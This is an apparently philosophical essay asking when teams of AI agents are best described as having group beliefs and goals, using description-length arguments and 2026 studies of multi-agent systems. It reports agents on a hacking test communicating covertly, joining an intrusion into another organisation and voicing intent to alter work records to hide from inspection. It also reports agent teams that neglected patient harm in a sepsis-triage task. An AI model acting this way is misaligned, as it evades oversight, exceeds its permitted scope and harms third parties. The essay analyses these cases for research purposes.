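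Suppose an operator tells 50 accounts to reduce support for a dam and never contacts them again. The goal is still the operator's, but we can't predict from it whether a given post will be about the dam's cost or the harm to fish. If the accounts write 3,000 posts and use both arguments equally often, recording which argument each post uses takes 3,000 bits. Now suppose the accounts keep their results in a shared file and learn that the cost argument works better in the city and the fish argument on the coast. We could predict the argument in most posts by saying the swarm believes this, though the operator may never have thought about it.

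A rule that each account uses whichever argument has done best in its area would be just as short as the belief description. That description would do better only if the same results also guided other choices, such as which pictures to use, which local groups to join and when to stay quiet. In that case the operator would have the goal and the swarm would have some beliefs about how to achieve it. Many firms are like this, with owners who want a profit and leave the firm to work out how to make one.

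The best documented cases of agents organising without instructions were accidents. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) examines two incidents from 2026 in which OpenAI's agents, which were meant to work separately, found ways to communicate. In the larger incident, about 1,200 agents taking a test of hacking ability exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into another organisation. They also shared a false belief that someone would check the records of their work to see whether they had solved the task legitimately. At least a fifth of the agents expressed interest in altering those records.

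Simon counts a proposition as a belief if the agents stated it and used it to guide their actions. By that standard, attributing the belief is useful, because without it we couldn't explain why agents tried to hide things from an inspection that never took place. But the agents got the idea from a document and from one another, so we can attribute it to each agent that had read the document or heard the claim. This also lets us account for the agents that refused to join in and those that challenged their peers. Simon therefore thinks it is more accurate to describe the collective as a range of responses than as a single actor.

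The full transcripts are not public, so outsiders can't yet compare the code lengths. The investigators also warn that their automated tools may have overstated how well the agents coordinated. If the transcripts became available, a useful period to examine would be the one after an agent inherited the founder's work and began directing hundreds of others. If the group's plans stayed the same while its coordinator changed, a group-level description might save bits there.

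### A manager and eight coders

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams that had assigned roles and a shared workspace. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal in the scenario if missed. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict because treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average to at least $1,445.

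Each team had one manager, which divided up the work, and eight coders. Teams usually caught fewer cases than a single agent using the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about one for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

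Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which people in a group leave a problem for someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent in each run had tested the whole program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. They calculated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team remained after accounting for these behaviours.

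| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Advantage left after allowing for the three behaviours | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

Once we know whether anyone tested, noticed a problem and tried to fix it, it matters much less whether a team or a single agent did the work. In Franklin and Robertson's terms, the three behaviours nearly screen off the difference. This description is group-level because it records whether any member did each of these things, but it needs only three yes/no answers per run and attributes no belief to the team.

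It would be shorter still to say that the team cared less about patients than a single agent did, but we wouldn't learn from it what to change. When the researchers told every coder that it was personally responsible for safety, the gap did not close. Naming one coder as safety lead, with permission to edit any file, worked much better. We can predict this if we describe the members, each of which keeps to its own part of the program even when it sees a problem elsewhere.

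The evidence for this explanation has limits. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its notes, although it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

### One agent for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams in which each agent worked for a different person and the group had no common goal. It compared them with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. In larger teams, a smaller share of agents ever acted. With Sonnet 5, that share fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

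In another setting, four programmers wanted their changes merged before a deadline, and some changes were worth more than others. The coordinator put the more valuable change first in at least 97% of pairs, while teams did so in 19% to 49%. The description "It wants to merge the most valuable changes first" therefore predicts the coordinator's behaviour well but is wrong about a team's more often than not. When the agents learned what order the release manager preferred, the Opus 5 teams did better than the coordinator. This suggests that a team's behaviour can come to fit a goal description when someone supplies the goal.

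It is also hard to say what these teams know. In a simulated clinic, the facts that made a patient's case urgent sometimes arrived over several calls. When Opus 5 teams failed to find these patients a timely appointment, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases. If we say the team knew the patient was urgent, we wrongly predict a timely appointment, but if we say it didn't know, we wrongly predict that sharing the facts would have solved the problem. Telling each agent not to send urgent patients elsewhere helped more. With that instruction and two others, success across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%.

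In a fourth setting, agents placed group orders, and one user had a special request, such as wanting only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time, because agents often ordered before reading their messages. To predict the order, we need to know what that agent had read, not just what "the team" had heard.

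*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives a simpler example of the same difficulty. Nine agents each chose between two services, A and B, without seeing one another's choices. All nine learned that A had just started working again. They had to split up to complete as many jobs as possible, but in some runs they all chose A and left B idle. A single rational agent with the same information would have sent some jobs to each. Applying one agent's rule nine times therefore predicts the result correctly, but describing the nine as one believer does not.

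### Philosophers on artificial group agents

Christian List, who developed the theory of group agency with Pettit, compares AI systems with firms in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021), noting that both are non-human agents with goals. He tentatively defends the view that AI systems, like firms, could be responsible for what they do under certain conditions. He proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it moral or someone has agreed to accept liability for it.

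*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that the first condition is too demanding for current technology. It also argues that an agreement to take on liability fills the gap only where we have independent grounds for holding a group responsible. If that is right, we can't use such agreements to avoid deciding which groups are responsible.

List compares a firm with an AI system. A team of AI agents raises both questions, since the members, the team or both might be agents. Philosophers have also begun to discuss groups made up of people and AI systems. The programme for the Institute for Ethics in AI's Oxford workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) included a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether such a group can be blameworthy, and one by Kendy Hess on organisational structure as a form of AI technology. Blame usually requires more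 than belief, such as the ability to respond to moral reasons. But if we want to blame a team for what it believed, it matters whether we could have learned as much from a description of its members.

### What would make belief talk save more

Suppose nine agents maintain a program and decide whether to accept 2,000 proposed changes. Any description of their decisions can refer to the proposals and the agents' notes without adding to its length. Describing the team as wanting the program to be secure and believing the claims in its notes about each part takes 250 bits. Describing the members takes 490 bits, 400 of them for how their model responds to notes and proposals, and this description gets 5% of the decisions wrong. A habit rule, "accept whatever passes the automatic tests", takes 40 bits and gets 15% wrong.

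| How the team works | Group beliefs | Members | Habit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent keeps its own notes | 1,694 | 1,063 | 1,260 |
| Shared notes, with contradictions left in | 1,460 | 1,063 | 1,260 |
| Shared notes, with contradictions corrected | 905 | 1,063 | 1,260 |
| The same, with a different model installed twice | 905 | 1,863 | 1,260 |

When the agents keep separate notes, they often disagree about which parts of the program are safe, and I have assumed that the group belief description gets 20% of the decisions wrong. Sharing notes that nobody corrects lowers this error rate only to 14.8%, if contradictory entries affect a fifth of the decisions and the description gets half of those wrong and 6% of the others. Once the team removes the contradictions, for example by adopting a premise-based procedure like the court's, the error rate falls to 6% and the group belief description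 becomes the shortest.

The team's beliefs will follow the facts only if correction involves evidence as well as consistency. Some agents in Simon's larger incident began signing their messages so that others could check who had written them. Signing did not correct the false belief about inspections, because the agents were repeating a claim that none of them had tested.

Replacing an agent with a copy of itself changes neither the member-level description nor the team-level description. Each time the owner installs a different model, the member-level description grows by 400 bits, but the team-level description stays the same if the new model pursues the same goal and relies on the same notes.

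Shared notes can also make belief talk unnecessary. If the notes contain the rule "reject any change to the login page", then "each agent follows the notes" is shorter than a description of what the team believes and wants. Belief talk adds more when the notes record facts, such as a March attack on the login page, and the team uses those facts in decisions the notes don't cover. An investigator could test this by changing one fact in the notes and seeing whether the team changed its test schedule, its warnings to users and its choice of what to repair first.
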